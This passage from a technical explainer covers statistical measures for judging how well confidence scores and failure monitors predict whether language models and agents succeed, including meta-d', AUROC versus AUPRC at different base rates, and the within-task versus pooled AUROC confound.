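d' therefore limits how good the confidence can be. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that nobody can tell which of their guesses will turn out right, so type-2 AUROC must fall as the share of guesses grows, even for an ideal observer. The size of the effect follows from the normal curves. The table assumes that both kinds of sentence are equally common, that the criterion is halfway between the two distributions, and that confidence can take any value.

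| d' | Correct answers | Type-2 AUROC of an ideal observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

Here AUROC rises with the success rate because an ideal observer has evidence about each answer, and that evidence gets stronger as performance improves. AUROC fell in the earlier example with three kinds of task because the predictor used only the kind of task and had less to distinguish as the model improved.

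Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the model gave. Suppose a model has a d' of 2 but a type-2 AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer with a d' of only 1 would get the same AUROC, so the model's meta-d' is about 1. The ratio of meta-d' to d', which psychologists call the M-ratio, is then about 0.5. In practice, researchers fit meta-d' to the counts of each rating among correct and wrong answers, rather than to the AUROC alone. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information behind the answers. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains further information between answering and rating.

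The method requires a task with two possible answers. The evidence must behave like a single quantity with normal distributions, which must have equal variance in the standard version. Confidence must draw on the same evidence as the answer. The method also requires the model's own confidence and choice, so an outside assessor's forecasts don't fit the theory.

### What happened when task performance varied

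Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the other two, rating its confidence from 1 to 5. Five of the nine model-task combinations illustrate the main results.

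| Model and task | d' | Type-2 AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, deleted "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek, sentiment | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5's AUROC varied from 0.73 to 0.87 between tasks, rising and falling with its d', but its M-ratio didn't change significantly. Over all nine model-task combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC and d' was 0.9. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing, but Mistral had the higher M-ratio, which suggests that it made better use of weaker information.

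When the three models did the same task, the two measures mostly agreed. On the deleted-word task, GPT-5 ranked first on both measures, with a d' more than twice that of either other model. In this study, the correction mattered mainly for comparisons between tasks.

Differences in d' probably explain only part of the variation in AUROC. The models used the full rating scale only on the sentiment task. When a model gives most of its answers the same rating, many pairs of correct and incorrect answers tie, and AUROC falls towards 0.5. On the speech-or-writing task, GPT-5 had a meta-d' of 2.0, which would give an ideal observer with finely graded confidence an AUROC of about 0.80. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.73, and coarse ratings are a likely reason for the gap.

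The M-ratio also correlated with d', with a rank correlation of 0.45 calculated from the nine published pairs of values. Nine pairs are too few to distinguish this correlation from zero or to establish that the two measures are independent.

### Is the ratio independent of performance?

Larger studies of people suggest that the M-ratio is nearly, but not completely, independent of task performance. Guggenmos analysed a public database of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants and found that the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each unit of d'. He also simulated observers who add random noise when they report their confidence. Their M-ratios dropped towards zero when performance was close to chance, and declined slightly once d' passed about 2. So two models with the same noise in their confidence reports could get different ratios if one was much better at the task.

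Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on easy and hard versions of the same tasks. Making the task easier raised type-2 AUROC by 2.29 standard deviations on average and meta-d' by 2.47. It lowered the M-ratio, which is meta-d' divided by d', by 0.18, so the division removes most of the dependence on difficulty but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrected more, by 0.58. Dividing AUROC by the value that signal detection theory predicts overcorrected by 0.39.

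*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* reports that people's M-ratios also depend on how cautiously they decide, which can change when an experimenter asks them to favour speed or accuracy. For language models, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that M-ratio depends on the confidence scale. LLaMA-4-Maverick had an M-ratio of 0.82 when it rated its confidence from 0 to 100 and 0.89 when it rated it from 0 to 20.

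Dividing by d' also makes the ratio unstable when d' is small. Even among participants with at least 400 trials and a d' above 0.5, Guggenmos found negative ratios in 2.4% of cases and ratios above 1.5 in 4%. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme case. Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Cacioli ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct at two levels of precision on the same 3,000 trivia questions from four subject areas. For arts questions, the M-ratio was 0.61 at the lower precision, the worst of the four areas, and 1.54 at the higher precision, the best. The two rankings of subject areas were uncorrelated, while type-2 AUROC ranked the areas identically both times. All the d' values were below 0.9 and shifted by different amounts in different areas, so dividing by them turned modest changes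 into a new ranking.

That result may be weaker evidence about the M-ratio in its proper setting, because trivia questions are open-ended. They don't offer two answers to choose between, so a hit rate and a false-alarm rate have no natural meaning. In the July 2026 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios reported in earlier versions for this reason. If an analyst treats "correct" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio is then close to 1 by construction, and any departure from 1 mostly reflects unequal variances. The same objection applies to Dai and Wang, who calculate d' from how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

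Most success predictors are in this position. A coding agent that tries to fix a bug isn't choosing between two answers, so there is no d' to divide by. Cacioli's replacement is an information measure that works for any kind of task. It measures how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, then divides that by the total uncertainty, which depends on the base rate. This adjusts for the base rate much as the skill score does, and it has the same limitation. For the perfectly informed predictor, the measure falls from 0.35 to 0.29 to 0.17 across its three models.

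## Why do precision and recall depend on how often the model succeeds?

Sampling more successes or failures at random does not change AUROC. It also does not change recall at a fixed cut-off, because recall is calculated only from successes. It does change precision, and any score that uses precision, because the accepted attempts include both successes and failures.

### From two rates to precision

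The true-positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that score at or above the cut-off. With a base rate of b, accepted successes make up b × TPR of all attempts and accepted failures make up (1 − b) × FPR, so

Precision = b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose a predictor accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures, and flags the rest as likely failures. It then flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes, so its true and false positive rates are the same whether we use it to find successes or failures. The table shows its results on 1,000 attempts by models with different success rates.

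| Success rate | Attempts accepted | Accepted attempts that succeed | Attempts flagged | Flagged attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 80% | 500 | 80% |
| 90% | 740 | 97% | 260 | 31% |
| 98% | 788 | 99.5% | 212 | 7.5% |

The predictor has the same TPR and FPR in every row. Its TPR is four times its FPR, so acceptance always multiplies the odds of success by four. A flag likewise always multiplies the odds of failure by four. At a 98% success rate, a flag raises the odds of failure from 1:49 to 4:49, a probability of only 7.5%.

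Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, used the formula to predict precision on a test set with a different base rate. He measured a classifier on 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives, then calculated the precision-recall curve it should produce with only 500 positives. The measured curve closely matched the calculated one.

The same arithmetic applies to real monitors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. It flags runs whose internal activations are unusually far from those of runs known to have succeeded. When the cut-off is set to flag 10% of successful runs, Naagarajan and Streif estimate its precision at 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% fail. Both figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures.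 In their test set, where 596 of the 660 runs were failures, catching 63% of failures and flagging 10% of successes would give a precision of 98%. They recommend using the monitor to rank runs for human review, because most of its alarms in realistic use would be false.

### One predictor, two AUPRCs

If scores are random, successes and failures are equally likely to pass any cut-off, so TPR equals FPR. The formula then gives a precision of b at every level of recall, so the area under the curve (AUPRC) is also b. The no-skill AUPRC is therefore the share of positives (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*), which is 1 − b if failure is the positive class.

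In a real example from *STEP*, the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 89.9% of the questions correctly on Belebele, a reading-comprehension benchmark. One predictor was the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next words. The paper's own predictor cuts off the model's written reasoning after each step, measures the probability of the final answer at that point, and averages these probabilities with more weight on later steps.

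| Predictor | AUROC | AUPRC for successes | AUPRC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| *STEP* | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Entropy is slightly better than chance by either measure, but the 0.91 alone could make it look excellent, and the 0.12 alone could make it look worse than chance. The *STEP* predictor is far better, but its AUPRC for successes had little room to rise.

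Comparisons between benchmarks can mislead in the same way. Qwen got 70.6% right on MMLU, a set of academic exam questions. The *STEP* predictor's AUPRC for failures was higher there than on Belebele (0.57 compared with 0.47), but its AUROC was lower (0.76 compared with 0.84). Failures were almost three times as common on MMLU, which raised the no-skill AUPRC from 0.10 to 0.29.

An AUPRC therefore can't be interpreted unless the paper states which outcome is positive and what share of the scored attempts had that outcome. *SteerConf* (2025), which studies stated confidence, avoids the problem by reporting and defining separate areas for correct and incorrect answers. *TCP_α* (2026), on music analysis, treats the area for errors as primary because errors are rare, and includes the other only for completeness. A paper should also say how it calculated the area, since joining points on a precision-recall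 curve with straight lines gives the wrong value. If it reports precision at a single cut-off, it should also report the recall at that cut-off.

### The case for AUPRC

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when the positive class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate why with a classifier that has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. Its precision is 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives, but 0.33 on five positives and fifteen negatives. Although the TPR and FPR are the same in both cases, two thirds of the positive calls a user sees in the second case are wrong.

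AUROC can also change little when a monitor improves in a way that matters a great deal to this user. Suppose 2% of attempts fail and a monitor with a single cut-off catches 80% of them. Reducing its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises AUROC only from 0.875 to 0.895, but it raises the share of alarms that flag real failures from 25% to 62%.

*VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases, still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier to support the claim that AUROC can mislead under severe imbalance. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that AUPRC is not better for imbalanced data. They found 424 papers that claim it is, 167 of them without a citation.

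### Which mistakes each area rewards fixing

Their argument starts by writing both areas as averages over the positives. When the cut-off is a given positive's score, FPR is the share of negatives that score higher, and the firing rate is the share of all attempts that score higher.

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of (FPR / firing rate)

AUROC and AUPRC both fall when negatives outrank positives. But AUPRC divides the penalty by the firing rate, which is small near the top of the ranking, so a negative near the top lowers it much more than one further down.

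Correcting one ranking mistake adds a fixed amount to AUROC, but the amount it adds to AUPRC depends on where the mistake is in the ranking. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative ranked immediately above a positive, and a correction as swapping the two. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts fail, and failure is the positive class. Any such swap adds 1/(10 × 90), or 0.0011, to AUROC. Moving the highest-ranked failure from second place to first raises AUPRC by 0.05, while moving the lowest-ranked failure from 50th place to 49th raises it by only 0.0004.

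They state as a theorem that correcting the higher-scored mistake always improves AUPRC more. This is true if precision falls steadily down the ranking, but a ranking that starts badly can be an exception. If a ranking has four negatives at the top, followed by three positives, a negative and a positive, swapping the first positive with the negative just above it raises precision at that positive from 0.20 to 0.25. Doing the same for the last positive raises precision there from 0.44 to 0.50, which is a larger gain. The theorem still holds as a general rule for predictors that rank reasonably well.

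The share of negatives appears in the AUPRC formula only as a constant multiplier, so the rarity of positives alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC or AUROC. McDermott and colleagues recommend choosing by how the model will be used. They favor AUPRC when only the top of the list matters, such as when picking a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They prefer AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind. They also prefer it for screening where missing a case is a serious error, because the cut-off is then low and mistakes far down the ranking matter most.

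Their last step concerns groups with different shares of positives. If the predictor is well calibrated on a group where positives are very rare, that group gets low scores, and the other group fills the top of the ranking. The correction that most improves AUPRC is then almost certainly within the group with more positives. The proof covers only the limit where the share of positives in the other group approaches zero, so they also simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positives. At each step, they generated 15 random reshufflings of the ranking and kept the one with the best overall score. Selecting by AUPRC improved the ranking within the 5% group and worsened it within the 1% group, while selecting by AUROC improved both. On four real data sets, the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives.

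### Easy and hard tasks in one ranking

In a pooled set of attempts, easy and hard tasks are groups of this kind. The two Django tasks are a small example. The agent succeeded in nine of ten attempts at django-10914 and one of ten at django-10973, and the difficulty-only predictor scored every attempt at the first task 0.9 and every attempt at the second 0.1. A monitor could improve on this by recognising the one unusual run at each task and moving its score slightly, to 0.85 for the failure and 0.15 for the success.

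| Run recognised | Gain in AUROC | Gain in AUPRC for successes | Gain in AUPRC for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure at django-10914 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.041 |
| The success at django-10973 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.090 |

Both improvements separate one run from nine others at the same task, and they raise AUROC equally. AUPRC for failures rises more than twice as much when the predictor recognises a lucky success on the hard task as when it catches the rare failure on the easy one. But an operator who mostly gives the agent tasks it can do, and wants warning when a run goes wrong, needs the second improvement more. If success is the positive class, AUPRC rises more for catching the rare failure.

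### Where each side is right

Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when events are rare. They point out that AUPRC tends to be lower in such cases because the two areas measure different things, so the gap is not evidence that AUROC is inflated. They also object that AUPRC combines discrimination with usefulness without stating how serious each kind of error is. In their example of ovarian tumours, surgeons who choose advanced surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. A monitor's operator can make a similar calculation. At a 98% success rate, the predictor that flags 80% of failures and 20% of successes raises about 13 alarms for each failure it catches. Reviewing them all is worthwhile if catching one failure is worth more than 13 reviews, so even a precision of 7.5% may be acceptable.

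AUROC is safer than AUPRC for comparing results across different base rates, but an operator can't tell from a good AUROC how many alarms will be false. Precision shows this, but only if it is measured at the failure rate the operator will face. An AUPRC from a test set where half the runs fail can't be used to judge precision in a deployment where 2% fail.

AUROC also has a weakness that AUPRC can avoid. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) mostly defend AUROC in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, but they found that adding negatives that score below every positive raises AUROC and leaves AUPRC unchanged. For a success predictor, such negatives could be failed attempts at hopeless tasks. The six invented attempts by models X and Y gave an AUROC of 0.83 and an AUPRC for successes of 0.81. Adding 27 failures with a score of 0.05 would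 raise AUROC to 0.98, while AUPRC would stay at 0.81. AUROC changes here, despite being invariant to resampling, because the added failures are easier to recognise than the original ones.

For users who care only about the top of a ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, restricted to cut-offs with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Two models for predicting antibody binding sites differed by 0.02 in full AUROC and by 0.07 in partial AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues reject partial areas because no fixed limit on one error rate suits every base rate and every weighting of the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives.

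### Rescaled precision

Subtracting the share of positives from precision, or dividing precision by it, does not correct for how often the model succeeds, as the predictor with rates of 0.8 and 0.2 shows.

| | 50% positives | 10% positives | 2% positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.075 |
| Precision minus share of positives | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.055 |
| Precision divided by share of positives | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
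| Precision gain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall gain | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.995 |

Richardson and colleagues found the same problem with AUPRC itself, where the effect of the base rate also depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

The last two rows come from Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*. With π as the share of positives, they define

Precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

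and recall gain in the same way, with recall in place of precision. Zero corresponds to a precision or recall of π, and 1 is perfect. Williams shows that precision gain simplifies to 1 − FPR/TPR, which doesn't contain the base rate. Recall gain still does, so the area under a curve of one against the other isn't free of the base rate either. When positives are very rare, recall gain is close to 1 at most cut-offs, so most points on the curve crowd against one edge of the plot, and Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, consider the area hardly usable.

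A different problem arises when positives are common. The curve leaves out every cut-off with a recall below π, because calling everything positive would score better on the combined measure of precision and recall that Flach and Kull use. If success is the positive class and the model succeeds 98% of the time, only recalls between 0.98 and 1 count. The area therefore omits the top of the ranking, which matters most to someone who wants a short list of safe tasks. *meval* (2025), a software toolkit for evaluating models, also warns that the area can be undefined when a small sample contains few positives, and offers a partial version. The choice between the ordinary and rescaled areas often affects which predictor scores best. Flach and Kull compared 30 models on each of 886 classification tasks and found that the two areas gave different best models in 24% of tasks.

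Siblini and colleagues remove the base rate by replacing b in the precision formula with a fixed reference rate. They call this calibration, although it is unrelated to matching predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The result is the precision the predictor would have if positives occurred at the reference rate, and the area under the precision-recall curve no longer depends on the test set's share of positives. However, someone has to choose the reference rate, which determines how heavily false positives count and can change which predictor ranks first. On four highly imbalanced data sets, a reference rate of 50% produced rankings closer to those of AUROC than to those of ordinary AUPRC. Siblini and colleagues advise using a realistic rate, such as a historical average. For a failure monitor, that would be the failure rate expected in deployment.

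The forecast depends on the true-positive and false-positive rates staying the same, and they may change if a stronger model replaces the one in the test set.

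## How can a predictor that knows only the task get a high AUROC?

The difficulty-only predictor, which gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty Django attempts. Most of that AUROC comes from pairs of a success on the easy task and a failure on the hard one.

### Counting the pairs

With nine successes and one failure at django-10914, and the reverse at django-10973, there are 10 × 10 = 100 success-failure pairs.

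| Success at | Failure at | Pairs | Result | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | success scored higher | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | tie | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | success scored lower | 0 |

The predictor scores 90 out of 100 points, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Only 18 of the 100 pairs contain two attempts at the same task. All 18 are ties worth half a point each, so the within-task AUROC is 9/18 = 0.50. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets the same two values from two questions with ten answers each.

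Any data set can be divided in this way. Call a pair same-task if one model made both attempts at one task, and cross-task otherwise. AUROC is the average credit per pair, so the pooled value is a weighted average of the values for the two kinds of pair:

Pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of success-failure pairs that are same-task. If a model has S_u successes and F_u failures on task u, and the whole data set has S successes and F failures, then

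w = Σ S_u × F_u / (S × F)

In the example, w is 18/100 = 0.18 and the cross-task AUROC is 81/82 = 0.988, so the weighted average is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. If the data include several models, two models' attempts at the same task also count as a cross-task pair, so differences between models can also raise the pooled AUROC.

### Adding more tasks

Suppose a benchmark has many tasks, half of them like django-10914 and half like django-10973, and the agent attempts each task ten times. Each task contributes nine same-task pairs, so same-task pairs grow in proportion to the number of tasks, while the total number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tasks.

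| Tasks | Same-task pairs | All pairs | w | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 100 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 180 | 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 4,500 | 6,250,000 | 0.00072 | 0.90 |

More attempts per task would not help. If every task has the same number of attempts, that number cancels out of the formula, leaving

w = (average of p(1 − p) over tasks) / (T × b(1 − b))

where T is the number of tasks, p is a task's observed success rate and b is the overall base rate. The average of p(1 − p) can't exceed b(1 − b), so w is at most 1/T.

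Real data sets match this pattern. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured a w of 0.00068 for a model that attempted 500 tasks ten times each, close to the invented benchmark's 0.00072. In their collection of 6,306 tasks, w was 0.000034. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues used smaller sets of mathematics and science questions, where about 1% of pairs were same-task pairs. For one of their confidence measures, the pooled AUROC (0.799) was nearly the same as the cross-task AUROC (0.801).

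Information about individual runs can raise pooled AUROC even when w is small. Suppose a monitor recognises every unusual run on the 500-task benchmark and adjusts its score as before, to 0.85 or 0.15. This resolves every tie correctly and raises the pooled AUROC from 0.90 to 0.99. Same-task pairs contribute only 0.0004 of that 0.09 gain. The rest comes from pairs such as a success at one easy task and a failure at another.

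Cross-task AUROC therefore reflects both task difficulty and the state of the run, and its value doesn't show how much each contributes. Averaging scores within each task gives a cleaner measure of how well a predictor ranks tasks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues average a model's confidence over all its answers to a question. They then take pairs of questions with different success rates and count how often the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) similarly replaces a task's individual scores with their mean to compute a between-task AUROC.

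### One attempt per task

If a model attempts each task only once, there are no same-task pairs, so w is zero and the pooled AUROC is entirely cross-task. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* points out that no pooled value from such data, however high, can by itself show that a predictor detects anything about the attempt. Differences in task difficulty alone can produce very high values if they are large enough. On the largest collection that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, scoring each run by the same model's failure rate in its other runs of the task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

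When each task has only one attempt, the remaining option is to compare the predictor with a baseline that is given only the question. If the predictor does better, that is evidence that it uses information beyond the question, provided the baseline estimates difficulty well. A predictor can beat a poor baseline just by estimating difficulty better.

Hathidara trained an agent to state its confidence at every step of a task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, training on recorded runs raised the pooled AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.46 to 0.85. The recordings contained only one run per task, so he could not calculate a within-task AUROC.

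When every step is scored, a predictor can also get a higher AUROC from the step's position in the run. If failed runs last longer, late steps come mostly from failures, so a predictor can do well by lowering its confidence as the run goes on. A predictor that used only step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.80 on WebShop, and 0.79 and 0.86 in two text-based game environments where the trained confidence reached 0.68 and 0.72. For live runs, which had six attempts per task, Hathidara also calculated an AUROC that compares only steps with the same number within the same task. This removes the effects of both task difficulty and step position.

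### When pooling lowers AUROC

Pooling can also hide skill if scores are on different scales in different tasks. Suppose a monitor scores each run by how many of the task's tests pass shortly before the run ends. Say django-10914 has 40 tests, and successful runs pass all of them while the failed run passes 30. Say django-10973 has 90 tests, and the successful run passes all of them while the failed runs pass 80.

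Within each task, the monitor ranks every pair correctly, so its within-task AUROC is 1. But in 81 cross-task pairs, it ranks a success with a count of 40 below a failure with a count of 80. Only the 18 same-task pairs and one cross-task pair are in the right order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.19. Dividing each count by the number of tests in the task would raise the pooled AUROC to 1, because every success would score 1 and every failure would score 0.75 or 0.89.

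Pooling can lower the AUROC even if the hard task doesn't have the higher scores. If both tasks had five successes and five failures, the raw counts would still give a pooled AUROC of only 0.75.

*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) found changes in both directions on UNO-Bench, a benchmark of questions about audio, images and video whose four parts differ sharply in difficulty. The table shows three measures of confidence in answers from the model MiniCPM-o 4.5. Self-consistency is the share of six sampled answers that agree with the most common one. The reasoning score depends on how closely the steps of the model's written reasoning relate to each other and to the input. For Self-Probing, the model is asked how likely its answer is to be right.

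| Measure | Plain average of the four parts | Average weighted by number of questions | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.656 | 0.654 | 0.638 |
| Reasoning score | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.650 |
| Self-Probing | 0.656 | 0.675 | 0.698 |

The middle column is calculated from the published AUROCs and the sizes of the test sets. Compared with those values, pooling lowers AUROC for the first two measures and raises it for Self-Probing. Ghinassi and colleagues attribute the rise to the model stating higher confidence on the parts where it succeeds more often.

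A change in weighting moves Self-Probing from just behind the reasoning score to ahead of it, and pooling then widens the gap, though they also cite the whole move as evidence that pooling is biased. Self-Probing is already ahead in the middle column, which involves no comparisons between parts. The part where it does worst has only 200 of the 2,984 test questions but makes up a quarter of the plain average.

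### Simpson's paradox and covariate adjustment

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship reverses when groups are combined. This happens with the test-counting monitor, where a higher count is associated with success within each Django task but with failure over all twenty attempts. The difficulty-only predictor is a milder case, because its strong relationship with success in the pooled data is absent within either task.

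Medical statisticians face the same problem and have a standard way to deal with it. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) describes a marker that is equally accurate at two study centres but has higher values at one of them. The centre is a covariate, a variable other than the disease that affects the marker. Age is another common covariate. Both the level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the blood and the risk of prostate cancer tend to rise with age. In a mixed-age group, PSA would therefore separate patients from healthy men partly by separating old from young.

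The remedy is to compare each patient only with healthy people who have the same value of the covariate. In *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy*, Janes and Pepe define a covariate-adjusted ROC curve this way and use it to measure the accuracy of PSA after adjusting for age. If PSA separates patients from healthy people equally well at every age, the adjusted curve is the same as the curve for any single age. Otherwise it is a weighted average of the curves for each age, with more weight on ages that have more patients.

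This applies to success predictors, with the task as the covariate and failure as the disease. The area under the adjusted curve is then a within-task AUROC that gives more weight to tasks with more failures.

Unlike ages, tasks have no natural order, so an analyst can't borrow information from neighbouring tasks when a task has few attempts. One substitute is to group tasks by estimated difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this by comparing only attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. Its method, which estimates confidence from records of past attempts, beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 AUROC before this adjustment and by 0.05 after it. Questions with the same score may still differ in difficulty, and a predictor that detects the difference will get credit for it.

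### Weighting the tasks

When each task is attempted several times, an analyst can calculate an AUROC for each task and average them, but the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.5 on a task with five successes and five failures, and 1 on a task with nine successes and one failure. The average is 0.75 if the tasks are weighted equally, but about 0.63 if they are weighted by their number of success-failure pairs (25 and 9).

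| Weight | Calculation | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | (25 × 0.5 + 9 × 1) / 34 | 0.63 |
| Equal for every task | (0.5 + 1) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Number of failures | (5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 6 | 0.58 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight tasks by their number of pairs, which gives the value in the identity. This gives more weight to tasks with many attempts and an even mix of outcomes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues weight questions equally for their main results, which describes performance on a typical question. But equal weighting gives a task with one failure as much weight as a task with a hundred, although the first task's AUROC is much noisier.

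*It's the Problem, Not the Path* reports a failure-weighted average AUROC of 0.496 and a pair-weighted average of 0.515 for a probe on a reasoning model's activations. Neither is distinguishable from chance. But among probes trained separately on each of 22 problems, three had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. Those three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they got 4% of the weight in the failure-weighted average, compared with the 14% they would get if problems were weighted equally. An average near 0.5 can therefore hide a few tasks where failures are easy to recognise.

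Picking the tasks with the highest AUROC afterwards is also risky. In the same paper, the highest single-problem AUROC was sometimes 0.76 even when the outcomes within each problem were randomly shuffled.

### Tasks that drop out

The within-task AUROC usually leaves out most of the data, because it compares successes with failures on the same task and so can use only tasks with mixed outcomes. In the three largest collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, between 22% and 28% of the model-task combinations had mixed outcomes. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues kept a larger share, 865 of 1,290 (67%).

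The within-task value therefore describes tasks that the model sometimes solves. Monitoring a run could matter most on these tasks, but restricting the value to them makes it harder to compare with other scores. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that confidence ranked questions better than it ranked answers to the same question. When they restricted both measures to mixed-outcome questions, the one for ranking questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, which removed more than half of the gap between the two measures. The remaining questions were harder to rank because they were more alike in difficulty.

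### Error bars

Attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about a predictor. If a predictor happens to work well on one task, it may rank most of that task's pairs correctly, and more attempts at that task would add little evidence about how it performs on other tasks. Resampling individual attempts treats them as independent, which usually makes the error bars too narrow.

A better method is to resample whole tasks:

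1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every attempt at each task drawn, and include the attempts twice if the task comes up twice.
3. Recalculate the within-task AUROC.
4. Repeat this many times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* used 2,000 draws, and its failure-weighted value of 0.496 had an interval of 0.466 to 0.527, even though each of the 22 problems had 256 attempts. Hathidara resampled tasks for live runs but individual steps for recorded runs. He warns that resampling steps understates the uncertainty because all the steps of a run share one outcome. Comparing two versions of an agent is even harder, since he could use only tasks on which both versions had mixed outcomes.

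### Shuffling outcomes within tasks

Shuffling the outcomes within each task, while leaving the scores in place, tests whether a predictor detects anything about individual runs. A task with nine successes and one failure keeps those totals, but the failure now belongs to a random run. Recalculating the within-task AUROC after each of many shuffles shows the range of values that chance alone would produce.

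Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for the standard deviation of that range, assuming pair weights and no tied scores:

√(Σ S_u × F_u × (S_u + F_u + 1) / 12) / Σ S_u × F_u

For the two Django tasks, the standard deviation is √16.5 / 18 = 0.23. With so little data, a predictor with no information about individual runs could easily have a within-task AUROC of 0.3 or 0.7. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 would take about 255 tasks with a nine-to-one split, or about 92 tasks with five successes and five failures each.

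Shuffling can also show how much of a pooled score comes from differences between groups. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) examined eye-tracking data from programmers who read two short programs and answered comprehension questions. A classifier that used only the spread of their gaze predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.72. After the answers were shuffled within each program, its AUROC still averaged 0.71. Most wrong answers came from one program, and the two programs had different shapes on the screen, so the classifier could score well by recognising the program.

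### The smallest detectable effect

A within-task AUROC that doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 may reflect an uninformative predictor or too little data. To distinguish the two, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues work out how large an effect their data could have detected. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the threshold is

0.5 + 2.80 × standard error

The multiplier is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the chance of detection. One of their collections had 142 mixed-outcome tasks after they excluded runs that were too long to process. The standard error was 0.0193, so the threshold was 0.554. A null result on those tasks is good evidence against a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more, but the true value could still be 0.53.

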